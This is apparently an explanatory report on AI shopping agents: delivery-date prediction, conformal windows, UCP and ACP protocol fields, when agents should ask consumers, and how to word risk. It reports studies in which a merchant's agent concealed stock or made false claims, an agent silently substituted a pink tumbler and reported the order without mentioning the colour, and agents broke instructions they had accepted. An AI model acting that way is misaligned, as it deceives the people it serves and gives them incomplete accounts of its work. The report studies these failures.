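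To train a model to predict the date by which 90% of orders arrive, the method assigns a penalty of 0.9 for each day that a parcel arrives after the predicted date and 0.1 for each day that it arrives before. Moving the prediction one day later lowers the total penalty by 0.9 for every parcel that arrives after the date and raises it by 0.1 for every parcel that arrives before. These changes cancel out when nine parcels arrive before the date for each one that arrives after it.

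An operator can fit one model to predict the date by which a parcel has a 10% chance of arriving, and another to predict the date by which it has a 90% chance. The days between them form an 80% delivery window, with a 10% chance that the parcel arrives earlier and a 10% chance that it arrives later. For a gift with a deadline, usually only the later date matters.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

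Windows from quantile regression are often too narrow when the model meets new orders. Conformal prediction corrects them by using past orders that the operator has kept out of the model's training. With 99 such orders and a target of 80%, the procedure is:

1. Use the model to predict a delivery window for each of the 99 orders.
2. Give each order a score equal to the number of days by which it missed its window. An order inside the window gets zero or a negative score, depending on how far it was from the edge.
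3. Sort the scores and take the 80th smallest.
4. Extend every new window by that number of days at both ends.

If the 80th smallest score is one day, a predicted window of December 14 to 17 becomes December 13 to 18.

The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new order is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the extended window contains the actual delivery date. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the windows will be much wider.

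The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means that the data would be equally probable in any sequence. A holiday peak breaks this assumption. If the 99 old orders are from October and the new one is from the week before Christmas, the new score is more likely to be near the top of the ranking, and the window will miss more than 20% of the time. The operator can reduce the problem by using orders from last December, giving recent weeks more weight, or widening all its windows as soon as misses become too common, but none of these steps fully restores the guarantee.

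Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all orders. If 3.28% of shipments are late, a method's delivery windows could miss every late shipment and still contain nearly 97% of all delivery dates.

Faulkner and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a model that first predicts whether a shipment will be late and then how late, with separate conformal corrections for late and on-time shipments. They tested it on the most recent tenth of the data, aiming for delivery windows that contained the actual date 80% of the time. The windows contained 82–85% of all delivery dates, but only 69–74% of those for late shipments. A simpler model did much worse on late shipments. At the location with the fewest shipments, its windows contained 77% of all delivery dates but only 20% of those for late shipments, even after a conformal correction.

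Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that logistics data change over time and so violate exchangeability. They therefore rely on these test results and don't claim the theoretical guarantee. An operator should do the same, and should examine late orders separately because they can miss the date the buyer needed them for, such as a birthday.

Conformal methods can also give the probability of meeting a deadline directly. Ye and colleagues add the model's errors on past orders to a single predicted date. Suppose the model predicts the gift will arrive on Wednesday, December 16. If 87 of 99 past orders arrived no more than two days after their predicted dates, the gift has about an 87% chance of arriving by Friday.

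This method was tested on the last two months of a dataset of more than 5 million orders placed between July 2023 and November 2024. Windows designed to contain 80% of delivery dates contained 82% and were 2.1 days wide on average. Windows designed to contain 95% of the dates did so, but were 4.6 days wide on average. A consumer who wants to be nearly certain that an order will arrive within the window therefore has to accept one more than twice as wide.

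These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Ye and colleagues excluded orders that arrived more than ten days early or late. A lost parcel that was delivered weeks late, for example, wouldn't have counted against the method.

### What the protocols tell the agent

Ye and colleagues' models used information from inside the supply chain, such as the queue at the warehouse, its stock and typical transit times between the carrier's hubs. An outside agent sees very little of this. If it shops through a browser, it has only what the page displays. A direct connection gives it structured data, but the two main protocols provide dates and statuses without any measure of how reliable they are.

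In the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google's direct checkout uses, a delivery option must have an identifier, a short title and a price breakdown. UCP (2026) also defines fields for the carrier, the earliest and latest fulfillment dates, and a description such as "Arrives Dec 12-15 via FedEx", but merchants don't have to fill them in. An agent may therefore receive an option called "Express Shipping" with no date.

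The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) also covers delivery and stock. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* requires merchants to list the available delivery options, and its examples include a carrier and the earliest and latest delivery times. It has an error message for out-of-stock items. In the payment company Adyen's implementation, the system checks stock with the merchant's server when the agent starts a checkout. This check is better evidence than an old listing, but another shopper can still buy the last item first unless the merchant reserves it.

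| Information | UCP | ACP |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time at checkout | Earliest and latest date, both optional | Earliest and latest time |
| Stock and quantities | Quantity ordered, current quantity and quantity fulfilled, in the order record | "Out of stock" message at checkout |
| Order status | Status of each item, plus a log of shipping events | Updates on confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds |
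| Probability of delivery by the date | No field among the delivery data | No field among the delivery data |

Parcels can arrive after the "latest" delivery time, and neither set of fields includes how often they do. The agent therefore can't tell from the data whether a seller's date is cautious or optimistic, even when the merchant gives the time to a hundredth of a second, as in OpenAI's example.

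After the purchase, ACP sends the agent updates on each stage of the order, according to the payment company Stripe. UCP gives more detail. The August 2026 version of its *Order Capability* divides delivery information into expectations, which are the seller's current promises, and events, which record what has happened so far. Events can include dispatch, a failed delivery attempt or a cancellation. Refunds and other later changes go into a separate list of adjustments.

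The status "fulfilled" could easily mislead an agent. In some of the protocol's examples, items get this status as soon as the seller ships them, so an agent that reads it as "delivered" could tell the consumer that a gift has arrived while it is still on a truck.

Sellers can also revise their expectations after the purchase, and the order record shows only the latest version. If the seller moves the date from Friday to Monday, the original promise may disappear from the record. Expectations also lack the separate earliest and latest dates that the agent may have seen at checkout. Instead, they have an optional text description and the date from which the seller can fulfill the order. The agent should therefore save the dates from checkout and every later change, because otherwise the operator may record a late parcel as on time.

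UCP's order data has no specific field for substitutions. However, UCP requires the order to list every item that was ever part of it, so a substitution would probably appear as one removed item and one new item. The agent can compare the items to find out what changed, but may not learn why.

A probability field wouldn't help much if sellers could enter whatever they liked, though it would be easy to add. A seller that gains sales by promising early dates would also gain by claiming a 99% chance of meeting them. It would be easier to check a count, such as the number of orders in the past 30 days and how many of them arrived by the latest date. An operator can already build this count itself from the dates at checkout and the later delivery events.

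### When the merchant's agent holds information back

The agent may also have to deal with a merchant's agent, which can withhold or falsify information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, October 2026) reports on more than 2,500 simulated runs in which agents worked for different people or companies. Each agent had documents and instructions that the others couldn't see.

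In one run, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents by a deadline. The merchant's agent had 40 in stock but said that only two were left and that the other six would have to wait for a factory delivery in 18 days. The shopper's agent noticed that this conflicted with a public shipping schedule, which listed a carton of the same tents leaving the warehouse well before the deadline. It asked how many tents were in stock. The merchant's agent refused to say, and the shopper's agent bought nothing, although it could have had all eight tents on time.

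Here the withheld information made the chance of success look too low. A merchant that wanted to secure a sale could make it look too high by claiming stock it didn't have. In both cases, an agent that accepts the claim puts a false figure into the stock step and carries the error into every later calculation.

In a second case, a buyer and a seller disputed a missing delivery. The buyer's agent gave one tracking number and reported that the carrier had delivered the parcel to the wrong address. The seller's agent gave another number and falsely claimed that the destination matched the order. The agent running the payment platform noticed that the tracking numbers differed, but accepted the claim about the destination. It held on to the buyer's $428 when it should have refunded the money.

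Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but they didn't check whether a document existed or an item was in stock. The researchers conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant, unless the protocol itself checks claims.

The study doesn't show how often this would happen in real shops, and the researchers state that their results concern which failures occur, not how frequent they are. They designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and in the tent scenario they assigned the merchant's agent to conceal something. The buyer's side of the problem seems more likely to carry over to real shops, since the agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and none checked such claims unprompted.

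An operator can therefore build the check into the purchase. For the tents, the agent could put all eight in a basket and see whether the merchant's checkout accepts them. This checks the stock system directly and gives the merchant's agent less opportunity to interfere. If the checkout result differs from what the merchant's agent said, the buying agent should look at other sellers and show the consumer both answers. It should also record the mismatch, because if a seller's agent was wrong about stock last week, the estimate for that seller's stock step should be below 94% this week.

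### Sellers with no record

Many sellers will have no useful record. The gift may come from a shop that opened last month, or from one where the operator's agent has never bought anything. In either case, the agent can use the record of a broader group, such as small sellers on the same marketplace that ship with the same carrier.

For delivery routes with no past shipments between the two full ZIP codes, Ye and colleagues used data from the wider areas that share the first three digits, or the first two if necessary. An operator can do the same with sellers, moving from the individual shop to similar shops in the same category and then to all small sellers on the marketplace. It should stop at the narrowest group with enough orders to give a stable rate and, if it can, use December orders for a December gift.

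The comparison group has to resemble the new seller. Shops that have survived for five years are probably more reliable than the average new shop, so their current record is too favorable. A better comparison is the first few dozen orders placed with each earlier seller, including sellers that have since closed.

The delivery window has to be wider because the agent doesn't know what kind of seller it is dealing with. Suppose half of the sellers in the group deliver in three to five days and the other half in eight to twelve. The agent can give one of these windows for a seller it knows, but for an unknown seller it has to allow for three to twelve days, even though no single seller's delivery times vary that much.

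If sellers in the group deliver by the promised date 88% of the time on average, an order from a seller picked at random has an 88% chance of arriving by that date, however much the sellers differ. But the agent should also give the range. If most sellers in the group fall between 70% and 97%, a consumer with an important deadline may prefer an established shop with a known rate of 88%, particularly when ordering several gifts at once, because a bad seller would deliver many of them late.

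The estimate should change quickly once orders come in. If the operator gives the group's 88% the weight of 20 orders and two of the new seller's first five orders are late, the estimate falls to (3 + 20 × 0.88) / 25 = 82%. Before any orders come in, the agent can report that it has no record for this seller, that similar sellers deliver on time about 88% of the time, and that some of them do so only 70% of the time.

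## Deciding when to ask the consumer before buying

Suppose the consumer wants the gift in blue, but the blue one has sold out and the seller still has it in green. The agent can buy the green one, buy nothing, or ask. It should ask rather than buy when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the consumer would reject the purchase, L is the loss if so, and c is the cost of interrupting. If an unwanted green gift would cost the consumer $15 in postage and trouble, and answering a message costs the equivalent of $1, the agent should ask when the chance of rejection is above 1/15, or about 7%.

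The agent can also leave the item out without asking. If an acceptable substitute is worth $10 more to the consumer than no gift, a $1 question is worth asking only if the chance of rejection is below 90%. The agent should therefore buy the green one if that chance is below 7%, ask if it is between 7% and 90%, and leave the item out if it is above 90%.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) credits Eric Horvitz with arguing in 1999 that software should decide this way whether to act or consult its user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that covers any question. The agent works out how good its best choice is now and how good its best choice would be, on average, after hearing the answer. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question has no information value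 if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do or how good its options are. For example, an agent would waste the consumer's time by asking which of two couriers to use if both charge the same and deliver on Thursday.

Asking whenever the agent is less than, say, 90% confident is simpler, but it ignores the size of the loss, so the agent would ask too many questions about cereal and too few about flights. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and a simulated shop where they had removed details from the requests. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worse when each question carried a large penalty. At the highest penalty in the guessing games, the best policy was to ask nothing, but the method still asked questions and ended up with a negative score.

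### What the rule assumes

The rule needs an accurate estimate of the chance of rejection, so the operator first has to correct the agent's confidence. In the earlier example, correcting it from 97% to 82% raises the estimated risk of a wrong order from 3% to 18%. The agent would have bought without asking at 3%, but 18% is well above the 7% threshold, so it should ask first.

The chance that a consumer would reject a purchase also differs from the chance that something goes wrong with it. If a gift has a 26% chance of not arriving by Friday, a consumer who has a card to hand over instead may accept that risk when another consumer wouldn't. The agent has to estimate how likely this particular consumer is to refuse the risk, and if it can't, it has a reason to ask.

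The rule assigns every interruption the same cost, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research showing that an interruption's effect depends on when it comes. A message during a meeting may cost far more than $1. Several questions in one message probably cost less than the same questions spread over an afternoon.

Finally, the rule assumes that the consumer replies correctly and that nothing changes in the meantime. In particular, the item must still be in stock and able to arrive on time. This assumption fails most often when the consumer is in a hurry.

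### Deadlines and refunds

A deadline can make asking either more or less attractive. On Monday the consumer has plenty of time to reply, but if the wrong gift arrives on Friday, there is no time to buy another, so the loss might be $40 rather than $15. With a $40 loss, the agent should ask the consumer whenever the chance of rejection is above 2.5%.

By Wednesday afternoon, there may be only an hour left to order for Friday, and a 50% chance that the consumer replies in that time. If the agent waits and gets no reply, the consumer has no gift, which costs $40, the same as buying one the consumer rejects. The expected cost of asking is therefore $1 + 0.5 × $40 = $21, so asking is better than buying right away only if the chance of rejection is above 52.5%.

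The agent can improve on both options by asking first, then buying just before the cutoff if the consumer hasn't replied. The consumer then gets an unwanted gift only if they would have rejected it and didn't reply, so the threshold falls to 5%. This works only if the item stays in stock for the hour and the consumer has agreed beforehand that silence means yes. It also doesn't work with a payment service such as ChatGPT Wallet, where the consumer has to approve each purchase.

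It is better for a buying agent to ask early and keep working while it waits. Wang and colleagues studied agents that can continue working while a question is pending, search for the answer themselves and withdraw the question if they find it. In their model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it loses less time waiting. A buying agent could ask for the consumer's size while it compares sellers, and withdraw the question if it finds the size in an old order.

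The loss from an unwanted purchase depends on whether the consumer can get a refund. If a $300 fare is non-refundable and useless on the wrong date, the agent should ask whenever the chance that the traveler would reject it is above a third of one percent, which in practice means nearly always. If the traveler can cancel for free with $5 worth of trouble, the threshold rises to 20%.

A refund helps only a traveler who notices the mistake in time. If there is a 10% chance that they don't, the expected loss is 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $300 = $34.50, and the threshold falls back to about 3%. An agent that relies on refunds therefore has to report what it bought clearly enough for the consumer to spot a mistake.

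Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested assistants whose users could correct them afterwards. Their method compares the value of asking with the value of acting and being corrected. On ambiguous questions, the calculation often favored acting without asking first, and the method needed fewer questions and corrections in total than when its answers were final. Every other method they compared on this point needed more. They also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as reasoning effort increased, so an operator shouldn't expect a higher effort setting to make an agent ask when it should. The users in these tests were simulated, and correcting an answer in a chat is much easier than returning a parcel.

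### What agents do when details are missing

Current agents ask much less often than they should. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on 130 tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps, including apps for groceries, shopping, flights and restaurant bookings. Each request leaves out details. The agent can infer some of them, such as which restaurant is "my usual", from 3,051 past events in the life of a fictional user, Jordan Avery. Only Jordan knows the others, such as how many people are coming to dinner. A second AI model plays Jordan and answers only what the agent asks.

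Ning and colleagues scored whether each agent carried out the required actions, such as making a booking, and whether it made the choices Jordan wanted. A task counted as a success only if every action and choice was right. Some information was known only to Jordan, and they also measured how much of it each agent obtained by asking and what share of its requests were useful, meaning that they produced a new piece of this information.

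| Agent | Actions carried out | Tasks fully successful | User-only information obtained | Useful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 47.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 36.2% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 36.2% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 31.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 30.0% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
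| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Even the best agent failed to ask more than half of the questions it needed to ask. The agents phrased their questions well, so the main problem was that they didn't ask often enough. Sometimes an agent didn't notice that it had a choice to make. When a user requested a round trip without giving dates, one agent accepted the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases, the agent noticed the missing information and guessed. One assumed that a ride "with friends" meant at most four people, and booked a car with one seat too few. Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking in its reasoning, but then guessed.

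When Ning and colleagues gave agents more of Jordan's history, the agents asked fewer unnecessary questions but became no better at asking the necessary ones. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 34% of the information that only the user could provide when it had no history, but only 21% when it had all of it. An operator that gives its agent years of purchase records may therefore cause it to guess more.

Newer models are now available, and the results are based on one fictional person. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the runs, although its verdicts on task success agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. The designers chose many of the missing details to differ from the apps' default settings. That makes the test harder than a typical shopping trip, where the consumer often wants the default.

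### The tumbler in the wrong color

In 13 of the 130 tasks, the option Jordan preferred was unavailable. The agent was supposed to notice, tell Jordan, and then buy an acceptable alternative or stop. Agents asked questions at 2.3 times their overall rate of about 0.2 per task, but that is still only about one question for every two tasks. All seven agents also got more of the user-only details right in these tasks than they did overall. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents respond better to a visible obstacle than to a gap they have to notice for themselves.

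In one task, the agent had to reorder Jordan's insulated tumbler. It found the right model in the order history, in cream. Jordan would also have accepted black. On the product page, the agent saw that another color, Rose Quartz, was selected and reasoned that cream might be out of stock. It tapped "Buy Now" to see what would happen and placed the order. It then told Jordan that it had reordered the tumbler, without mentioning the color.

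This is a silent substitution, which means replacing the requested item or option without telling the consumer. The agent should have asked before buying, because many people care about the color of something they use every day. Even if it didn't ask, it should have reported that it ordered the pink tumbler, so that Jordan could try to cancel before it shipped. The rules on sellers' substitutions don't help here, because the seller sent exactly what the agent ordered.

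Other agents failed in ways that did less damage. One couldn't find the ribeye steak Jordan wanted and ran ten different searches until it reached the 50-step limit with an empty cart, although Jordan would have taken a strip steak from another store. Another left Jordan's usual orange chicken out of a grocery order without looking for an alternative or asking. These cases illustrate the kinds of failure, but 13 tasks are too few to estimate how often each one happens.

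### Making agents ask more

Ning and colleagues also tried adding a clarification phase, in which the agent reads the request and the history, lists what it can't resolve, and asks about it before opening any app. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and it obtained 85% of the information that only the user could provide, up from 26%. But the share of its requests that were useful fell from 60% to 43%.

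We can use the ask-or-proceed rule to check whether the extra questions are worth asking. Sonnet went from 0.24 to 1.37 questions per task and succeeded on about 15 more tasks in every hundred, so each additional success took roughly eight more questions. At $1 per question, the phase is worthwhile if a failed task costs the consumer more than about $8. A failed order probably costs that much for a flight or a gift, but not for a carton of milk.

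A clarification phase before shopping can't reveal that an item has sold out. The agent needs a second chance to ask once it has seen the stock, the final price and the delivery date.

In September 2026, Wajo, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, published *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation that counts the drawbacks of asking the user as well as the benefits. The researchers tested Fo, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, and three base models with minimal instructions in a simulated world of businesses and people. They used 104 errands to measure completion and 60 traps to measure trust. A trap tempts the assistant to do something the user hasn't approved, such as paying more than the agreed price.

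Each trap has at least one matched control, which differs only in a detail that makes it right to act. In one kind of trap, the user hints at sending a message but says no if the assistant asks. In the control, the user says yes, and the assistant has to send the message. An assistant that refused everything would therefore fail every control, even though it would pass every trap.

| | Errands completed | Traps passed | Controls passed | User replies per control run |
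|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 91% | 0.42 |
| Base models | 50–64% | 59–75% | 94–95% | 0.06–0.19 |
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 92% | Not recorded |

Fo performed best on errands and traps, but it was slightly more likely to hold back when it should have acted, and it needed more replies from the user. Whether those extra replies are worthwhile depends on how common traps are in real life, which Olieslagers and colleagues didn't measure. If one errand in ten contained a trap, Fo would need about 14 more replies than the best base model for every violation it avoided. That many replies would be worthwhile to avoid buying the wrong $300 flight, but not to avoid buying the wrong brand of rice.

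Because Wajo designed the tasks and sells the assistant that won, an independent test could easily produce a smaller gap. Wajo also hasn't checked how well its AI graders agree with human raters, although its staff read every violation the graders flagged. The simulated user made the wrong decision 11% of the time, and the researchers excluded the runs where this could have changed the result.

For shopping, the larger problem is that most of the traps concern emails and private information, and only three involve spending more than the user approved. Fo overspent in none of its nine runs on those three, while every other system overspent in three of nine. That result is encouraging, but three tasks are too few to establish much.

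### Instructions given in advance

A consumer can avoid many questions by giving the agent instructions beforehand, such as "no substitutes" or "refund if late". Grocery services already work this way. Deliveroo's *How to substitute unavailable items* lists three choices for a customer whose item is out of stock: replace it, remove it or cancel the whole order. Replacement is the default, so an agent has to change the setting to refuse substitutes.

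Grocers have a practical reason not to ask about every substitution, because a store usually finds that an item is out of stock while packing the order, a few hours before delivery, and a slow reply holds up the packing. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) describes checking with customers at this stage as disruptive, and mentions automated text messages that let them accept or reject a particular substitute. Walmart emails customers a suggested substitute and gives them a limited time to respond, according to RetailWire's *BOPIS substitution processes need work*. A buying agent could answer such messages within seconds, but only if it already has the consumer's preferences.

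The best evidence on which substitutes shoppers accept comes from *Sorry, the product you ordered is out of stock* (Hoang and Breugelmans, 2022). In a simulated online store, 3,405 British shoppers chose a product, learned it had run out, and were offered a substitute. Whether they accepted it depended heavily on the product, what the substitute had in common with it, and whether they had bought the substitute in the past year.

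The table applies the ask-or-proceed rule to some of their results. We assume that an unwanted grocery item costs the shopper $3, an acceptable one is worth $3 more to the shopper than receiving nothing, and a question costs $1. With these values, the agent should ask if the chance that the shopper will reject the item is between 33% and 67%.

| Substitute | Rejected by | What the agent should do |
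|---|---|---|
| Cereal, same brand but another flavor, not bought before | 83% | Leave it out |
| Cereal, same flavor but another brand, not bought before | 65% | Ask |
| Margarine, same brand but another variety, not bought before | 39% | Ask |
| Cereal, same flavor but another brand, bought before | 21% | Buy it |
| Frozen pizza, same flavor but another brand, bought before | 6% | Buy it |

Most shoppers would accept a substitute pizza but not a substitute cereal, so neither "no substitutes" nor "always replace" works for both products. A better instruction might allow substitutes the consumer has bought before, and require the same flavor for cereal and the same brand for margarine. Hoang and Breugelmans estimate that choosing substitutes by rules like these would raise acceptance from 66% to 75%. Consumers would still reject one substitute in four, so the agent would need to ask less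 often but would still need to ask sometimes.

Shoppers in the experiment spent no real money, and the pizza figure comes from only 49 people. Auburn University (2022) also reported a difference between types of product. Shoppers who pick up online orders at a store are more likely to be satisfied with substitutes for staples, such as ketchup or paper towels, than for indulgences, such as coffee or perfume. A gift is probably more like an indulgence, so an agent shouldn't assume that a consumer's general permission for grocery substitutes covers gifts.

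Whether an agent should get instructions in advance or ask about each problem depends largely on how often the problem comes up. If each item has a 3% chance of being replaced, a weekly order of 30 items would lead to about 47 questions a year. One careful conversation about substitutes would take much less of the consumer's time. For a gift or a flight, the consumer may never face the same choice again, and an individual question can include the actual substitute, price and delivery date. However, suggesting a substitute can influence the consumer's choice. *Opportunities for active stock out management in online stores* describes an online grocery experiment in which suggesting a replacement made the choice easier and made shoppers considerably more likely to pick the suggested item. If an agent offers only the same gift in green, the consumer may accept it even though they would have preferred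 a different gift in blue.

The instruction "refund if late" doesn't tell an agent how late is too late or whether to look for a replacement. If the consumer specifies both when ordering a gift, the agent can cancel as soon as the seller reports a delay, while there may still be time to buy another gift. The agent can't promise a refund, however, because a delay by the carrier may not qualify for one.

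Agents don't always follow the instructions they accept. In one of Wajo's tasks, the user told the assistant never to copy his wife on emails to vendors. All three base models agreed, but in every run they copied her after a tile company added her to the thread. Fo without its guardrails did the same, even though it had saved the rule to her contact card. OpenClaw and the full version of Fo followed the rule.

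An operator should therefore store an instruction such as "no substitutes" outside the model and have ordinary software enforce it at checkout. The software can compare the item, color and size in the basket with the request, and block payment if any of them differ and the consumer hasn't approved the change. This check would have stopped the purchase of the pink tumbler even though the agent did not identify a reason to ask.

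## Telling the consumer how likely a problem is

When the agent asks the consumer to accept the risk of a late gift, the answer may depend on how the agent words that risk. In the four-step example, the gift has a 74% chance of arriving by Friday, December 18. The agent could express this in at least six ways:

| Form | Wording for the gift | What the consumer can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Single date | Arrives Thursday, December 17 | That it may come on another day |
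| Date range | Arrives December 15 to 18 | How often orders miss the range |
| Phrase | Will probably arrive by Friday | How probable "probably" is |
| Percentage | 75% chance of arriving by Friday | Which past orders the figure comes from |
| Frequency | 3 in 4 orders like this arrive by Friday | How closely those orders resemble this one |
| Picture | 20 dots on a calendar, 15 of them by Friday | What happens to orders that never arrive |

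Researchers have tested most of these forms, though usually with bus times, climate reports or news articles rather than parcels.

### Dates and dots

Bus apps have much the same problem as delivery pages because they usually show a single predicted time. For *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) surveyed 172 users of one such app, OneBusAway. The information users most wanted that the app didn't offer was the chance that a bus's displayed status was correct.

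While designing a new display, Kay and colleagues found that people ignored the probabilities if the predicted time was too prominent. They solved this by printing the time on top of the probability graph, so that anyone who read one would also see the other. An agent that shows "Thursday" in large type and "75%" in small print underneath will likely have the same problem.

The researchers then asked 541 people to use four kinds of graph to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes. The best was a quantile dotplot, which shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, one dot each, that the reader can count. With 20 dots, people's estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the true chance was 50%. That was only about 1.15 times more precise than estimates from a smooth curve. A plot with 100 dots was no better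 than the curve, perhaps because few people want to count that many.

People can read a probability correctly and still make a poor decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore had 408 people each make 40 decisions about when to leave for a bus, with a cash bonus at stake. Participants earned coins for time spent at home or at their destination and lost coins for time spent waiting at the stop. By the end, the choices of those who saw a 50-dot quantile dotplot were worth 97% of the best possible average payoff, 5 percentage points more than the choices of those who saw only a single arrival time, and were also more consistent.

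Stating the probability in a sentence had mixed results. Some participants were shown a time and told there was a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would come then or later. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as the dots, but the 85% version was little better than a single time. Bus riders can leave at any minute, so the probability given may not be the one they need. The problem is easier for a gift buyer with a Friday deadline, because a sentence giving the chance of arrival by then tells them most of what they need to know.

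*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that each forecast in the bus experiment had a different average, so a perfect reader could have worked out the whole forecast from the single time. The dots gave such a reader no extra information, so they must have helped by making the uncertainty easier to use. With parcels, two orders can have the same expected date but very different risks of delay, so showing only a date could do more harm in shopping than showing only a time did in the experiment.

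A picture is most useful when the consumer's deadline is flexible, such as when the party could move to Sunday. For the gift, 15 of the 20 dots would fall on or before Friday and three would fall later. The other two represent orders that the agent gets wrong or the seller cancels or changes, and they need a separate box. If the agent left them out, the consumer would see 15 dots out of 18 and conclude that the chance of getting the right gift by Friday was 83% instead of 75%.

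Voice assistants can't show dots. *From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared speech, text and graphs for forecasts of overnight temperatures. People trusted speech the most, but it sometimes led them to make risky decisions. They made the most rational decisions with text and graphs, although those who read text felt less confident in their decisions. An agent that describes a risky order aloud should probably send the figures to the consumer's phone before asking for approval.

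### What "likely" means to different readers

Phrases such as "very likely" feel natural, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) officially defines them in its reports, using "very likely" for a chance above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads these phrases, collecting nearly 11,000 responses to eight sentences from the reports, across 25 samples of people and 17 languages. People put the probabilities much closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and many took "very likely" to mean something less certain (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase.

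Redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage also helped, but only partly. About 26% of the estimates from British and Australian readers fell in the intended range under the IPCC's definitions, compared with around 40% under definitions based on how Americans use the words.

Experts don't agree on these words either. *Likely* starts at 66% on the scales of the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority but at 60% on NATO's, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when it described an avalanche. One took it to mean 8 slopes in 100. People may call an 8% chance likely if the outcome is bad enough.

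The stakes also affect how people interpret words like "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites an experiment in which people read "possible" as more probable for deafness than for insomnia, though both were equally common. By the same logic, a parent may take "a delay is possible" as a serious warning for a birthday present but ignore it for printer paper.

An agent can use a phrase to describe a probability if it puts a number beside it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. On average, people's ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% when they saw only the phrase and by 66% when the numbers followed it in brackets. Putting the numbers behind a link or in a pop-up was little better than giving the phrase alone.

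### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

The largest experiments on admitting uncertainty suggest that the wording matters more than the admission, which is relevant to an operator who may worry that an agent will look unreliable if it admits a one-in-four risk. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

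In the first experiment, people read a figure for unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a minimum and a maximum, and some also read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". The average trust score was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence reduced it by 0.55. On the BBC's website, readers noticed the uncertainty when the article gave a range, but they didn't trust the figure any less.

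The word "estimated" didn't affect trust or make the figure seem less certain. Online shops commonly label a date "estimated delivery", which probably gives shoppers very little warning that the date is uncertain.

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a figure, people's sense of how uncertain the figure was stayed about the same. A consumer may also see little difference between a narrow delivery window and a wide one, unless the agent explains what each means for a Friday deadline.

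These experiments concerned present facts, whereas a delivery date is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes mixed results in other studies, including one in which people who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that an agent can report uncertainty without losing some of the consumer's trust.

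Some loss of trust is appropriate, though, because a buyer should rely less on an order with a 74% chance of arriving on time than on one with a 98% chance. Confident speakers also lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, according to research cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. They are more persuasive at first, but trust in people who hedge holds up better. If an agent promised Friday delivery for every order with a 74% chance of arriving by then, about a quarter of its buyers would find that the promise was wrong.

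### How people read an AI's confidence

People are poor at judging from an AI system's ordinary prose whether it is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people how likely answers from three older models were to be correct. Each model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers, separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Estimates by people who read the models' normal explanations had an AUROC of only about 0.6, not much better than guessing (0.5).

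Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. A buying agent that adds a paragraph about the seller's excellent reviews may therefore make a risky order look safer without helping the consumer judge the risk.

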